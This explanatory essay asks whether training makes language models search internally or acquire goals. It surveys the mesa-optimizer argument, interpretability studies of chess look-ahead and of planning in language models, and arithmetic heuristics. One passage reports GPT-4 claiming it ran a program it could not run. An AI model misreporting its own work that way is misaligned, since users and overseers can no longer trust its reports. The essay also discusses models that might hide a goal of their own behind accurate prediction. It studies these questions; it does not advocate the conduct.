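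A model needs to search only if no shortcut gives the same probabilities with the computation available. In the experiments with cellular automata, the networks that filled in missing cells may have learned to test candidates, while those that predicted rule 54 directly seem to have learned shortcuts. Even when a network searches in one domain, training favors a general search procedure only if sharing it improves prediction across problems as different as chess moves and steps in a proof. Such a procedure needs a standard for choosing between candidates, but that standard doesn't have to be a fixed goal of the network, because the text can supply a new one each time, such as White's interests on one move and Black's on the next.

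### The case for a general procedure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main argument that training might produce search. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside the system. A network that training has turned into an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer*. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Similarly, a low loss doesn't show that a network searches.

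The argument depends on the length of a network's description. Suppose a network has to output a path through a maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering two ways to go. Storing the path takes 10,000 bits, but a program that can find a path through any maze might take 4,000. If training favors short descriptions, it could produce the general program even though it used only one maze.

Variety strengthens the argument. In a simple model by Hubinger and colleagues, an environment contains N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimization by itself in every situation, and it divides the rest evenly among the situations. Each situation then gets

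(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. To see what this implies, take P = 1,000,000 and assume that f(x) = 1,000x²:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search adds almost nothing when a model faces only a few situations, because training can prepare it for each one. When there are too many for that, it helps to build a network that can compute what to do when a situation comes up.

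Although internet text is varied, it doesn't fit the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Most sentences share grammar, facts and habits of reasoning with millions of others, so training on one helps with the rest. Another assumption is that building a searcher takes about the same amount of training in any environment. That is plausible for mazes of different shapes, but much less so for text, where a searcher might have to consider chess moves in one passage and medical diagnoses in the next.

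Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument that applies more directly to text. People often plan, so a system that predicts people may need to represent planning, and it could then use the same mechanism to make its own plans. But representing the results of planning may be enough for prediction. The Maia networks predict the moves of human chess players without an explicit search, and adding one made their predictions worse.

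### The case against

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Developers spend far more computation on training a network than on any single use of it, so it often makes sense for training to do the work in advance and leave behind well-tuned heuristics. This is the same idea as amortized inference. A limit on running time also favors stored answers over search, since reading out the stored path is faster than having the maze program explore dead ends.

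Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the search procedure through small improvements. A partly formed search procedure may be useless, like a nearly correct circuit for computing a hash, whereas a heuristic that is right slightly more often than chance lowers the loss immediately.

The design of a transformer also weakens the argument from length. A program can store the instructions for a loop once and run them a thousand times, but an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so ten rounds of search in a single pass may require about ten copies of the search machinery. Even the search procedure with the shortest program may therefore not be compact when implemented as a network.

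*LLMs and computation complexity* points out that a model does the same amount of computation to complete "The richest country in North America is the United States of" as to give the result of applying a hash function 500 times. This fixed amount of computation limits how many steps can depend on one another, which rules out search of unlimited depth. It doesn't rule out a shallow search that might help predict the next word, because a layer can process many candidates in parallel.

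In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network that plays chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now play at grandmaster level without any search outside the network, so researchers can look inside one and check whether it has learned to search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, run without its usual search program. The network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so its training task resembled predicting an expert's conclusions without seeing the reasoning.

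They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Then they used *activation patching*, running the network on the original board but replacing its internal values for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If the probability of the right move fell, the original values contained information the network needed.

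Patching the square where the player's *following* move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55. A probe could also read the following move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network.

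Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. But search in the sense used here requires more than following one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players'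 moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak.

So the network probably does some search in chess, but the components it uses are specific to that game. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In each puzzle, they took the components for the piece that would make the later move and blocked the information those components carried from the square where it would land. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Cruz found that even within chess, the important components depend on the kind of position, for example on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Neither study suggests a procedure that would also work on a proof.

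Even in chess, look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the right move at an intermediate layer but ended up choosing a wrong one. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

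Look-ahead worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles, but the last layers replaced the winning move, typically a sacrifice, with a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The search that produced the training data would have put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so the training target doesn't explain the failures. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on this network's output, and learned preferences that suit most positions can outweigh it.

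### Planned words in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of planning in a language model. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's internal values down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the concept of green instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

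Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished chat model, so the result doesn't show how much of this came from pretraining. But training a model to predict other people's text does favor anticipating words. Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the author's next noun is "accountant" with a probability of 80 percent, "auditor" with 5 percent and "bookkeeper" with 15 percent. The right probability for "an" is then 85 percent. To predict the article, the model has to estimate which noun the author has in mind, and when the same model writes, that estimate works as a plan for its own noun.

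Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested sentences like this one on Qwen-3 models. They call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters recognized more than 80 percent of the cases that needed "an". It had features for words like "accountant", and suppressing them made it worse at choosing "an". Making such features five times as strong corrected many of the models' mistakes.

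Rhymes gave much weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of couplets with a proper rhyme, but it mostly began the second line without preparing for the ending and retrieved the rhyme near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme about 40 percent of the time by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The model represented the sound the line should end in, but it didn't build the line around a particular word.

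They conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal, using different mechanisms for different tasks and learning common tasks first. They also suggest, following work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, that pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability, it is penalized for that one prediction, but it then continues from the author's "an". A model that learns from its own writing has to continue from the wrong article if it wrote one.

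*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined what models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families represent at the line break before the second line of a couplet. In the largest model of each family, a probe could find information there about the coming rhyme. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the internal values at the line break with values from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, and those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

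The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Probes can easily mislead, because a model with 70 billion parameters had the rhyme available at the line break but did not use it there, while a smaller model from another family did.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more widespread signs of planning, even in the smallest models it tested. Its measures of planning rose with model size and with instruction tuning, so tests on chat models may overstate how much planning pretraining produces. Hanna and Ameisen's main results also come from models trained further after pretraining. None of these studies found a single planning mechanism that a model applies to every task. Their results look more like inference about the author's next words, and this inference sometimes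 also shapes the words before them.

### Arithmetic and orbits

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that matter most when several language models do simple arithmetic, and tested what each one responds to. Many recognize a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that go with it. This differs from the short, general method for addition that networks should learn according to the argument from description length.

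For 68 + 86, for instance, one group of neurons might favor answers between 150 and 160 while another favors answers ending in 4. Neither group is enough to determine the sum, but together they select 154. Nikankin and colleagues found that such combinations of heuristics explain most of the models' accuracy. The models can answer problems they have never seen, so they aren't just recalling memorized answers, but they don't use the method taught at school either. If a network doesn't learn a single procedure for addition, it may not learn a single procedure for every kind of search.

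In the planetary experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), the network also predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. The researchers looked for the law by training the network further to give the forces on the planets, then fitting formulas to its answers. Newton's law is far shorter than a collection of special rules, so this result also counts against the idea that prediction reliably leads to the shortest explanation.

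A network could predict a planet's position well without the law by extending the planet's recent path. If the position along one axis has been 10.0, 10.9 and 11.7, the steps were 0.9 and 0.8, so a good guess for the next step is 0.7. This calculation doesn't use mass or force. A more accurate predictor would eventually need the force, but only to correct a small remaining error.

The orbit experiment tested for a general law, not for search, and the network's original task did not involve forces. Larger networks or more varied data might also give the general method an advantage. But both studies show that accurate prediction can rely on many local rules even when a single short procedure exists.

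### Search on the page

A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a search that no single pass through the network performs. Squaring a 3 × 3 matrix takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions. *LLMs and computation complexity* reports that GPT-4 got the answer right when it wrote out the steps and wrong when it had to give the result directly. Writing out the steps means each pass only has to do a small part of the work, because the text stores the results of earlier passes.

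The same applies to search. A model looking for a number that satisfies an equation can write "try 3", work out the result, write "too small" and try 4. The weights must encode how to suggest a candidate, check it and continue sensibly after a failure, but the model doesn't have to keep track of every candidate in a single pass, because its earlier attempts are on the page. This routine is much the same for an equation, a proof or a faulty program, so it can be general even if it draws on specialized knowledge.

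Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty with the argument from length. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, but the model reuses all of them for every token it writes. A procedure that the weights contain once can therefore run thousands of times, like a loop in an ordinary program. Hubinger and colleagues predicted something close to this when they argued that the ability to save intermediate results makes learned optimization more likely. Since people publish worked solutions and discussions of failed attempts, a model can begin to learn such a procedure from prediction alone.

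In ordinary pretraining, however, the model cannot write out its own reasoning before it predicts, even when the author left out the reasoning behind a conclusion. A model's success at searching in writing is therefore weak evidence that it searches internally when it predicts.

The written steps don't always produce the answer, either. The same post describes asking GPT-4 to find four numbers in a list that added up to a given total. The model wrote a program, stated that it had run it and gave a correct answer. But it had no way to run programs, and when the program was run, it returned a different set of four numbers, so the model must have found its answer another way.

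Training can also build reasoning that a model once wrote out into its weights. Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a chess network that guides a search, and describe reinforcement learning as training successful chains of thought back into the model. After enough training, the model may directly give an answer that it once had to search for.

### What imitation produces

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the source of a language model's abilities differently. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". A person who hears somebody say a word imitates the speaker only if they want to. A model that has learned to expect a word in some context will produce it there when sampled, without needing a desire to imitate or a plan that involves the word.

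Byrnes therefore thinks that when a current model takes a skillful step, 99 percent of the explanation is that people would do so in similar circumstances. He supports this with invented figures for a difficult proof. An untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing it, which rises to 0.1 percent after pretraining and to 30 percent after the later stages. Pretraining thus contributes about 156 bits, or 95 percent of the total, and the later stages about 8. But most of the 156 bits may account for writing English sentences and valid notation instead of random characters, and the 8 bits could include the step that makes the proof work. Counting bits therefore doesn't show which stage supplied the difficult part.

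Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, goes further and argues that an AI has only two practical ways to do impressive things. It can imitate people, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks a model given the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the subject and the usual misunderstandings, but not the process of learning in a form that would let it invent a new field.

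One commenter objected that this describes a failure to imitate people, not a limit on imitation, since people did invent writing and mathematics. The objection is right about a perfect predictor, because predicting the thousandth diary well would reward a model for representing how confusion turns into understanding. But Byrnes's claim is only about what models learn in actual training. A model can lower its loss on the diaries by learning the subject and a typical sequence of mistakes, just as a network can predict orbits without learning Newton's law. The claim is therefore plausible for pretraining, but nobody has tested it directly.

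Byrnes allows that somebody might get language models to go far beyond their human training data. He thinks this would mean modifying them to draw on consequentialism, so their abilities would no longer come mainly from imitation.

Byrnes also criticizes Yudkowsky's image of the predictor as an actress. He thinks it relies on the human kind of prediction, in which a person first forms an expectation and then decides what to do about it. A base model has no second step, so nothing in it decides whether to play the part. This seems right as a description of sampling, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about ability, because a predictor can represent more than the person it predicts without wanting anything. Maia-2, for example, represents threats that weak chess players overlook.

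### Why predicting goals doesn't supply one

To predict a chess game, a model has to represent both White's aim of winning and Black's, often within the same sentence. A negotiation or a detective novel may involve a dozen people who want incompatible things. The model has to use each person's goal to predict that person's words, then stop using it when somebody else speaks. Such a representation is a hidden variable, like a chess player's skill or a coin's bias.

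Pretraining also doesn't reward a model for influencing anything. The author has already written the next token, and the model's probabilities can't change it. Raising a word's probability to steer the story would only increase the model's loss whenever the author had written something else. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's output determines what happens next and what score it gets, so training can reward steering.

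To acquire a goal of its own, a predictor would need a standard for judging outcomes that stays the same from text to text, and it would need to choose its outputs by that standard. Training would also have to preserve this machinery even though it takes up capacity without making predictions more accurate.

A low loss can't rule out that a network predicts text only as a means to some other goal, because such a network would have the same loss as an equally accurate one with no goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent is rewarded during training for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. This argument shows only that such a network is possible, and none of the studies of model internals described here tested for one.

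A model without a goal of its own can still produce goal-directed behavior. If a prompt describes a determined fraudster and a program carries out whatever the model writes, the program will send the fraudster's emails. The plan in those emails depends on the prompt, and a different prompt would give the same model a different character with different aims, but this makes little difference to the person who receives them.
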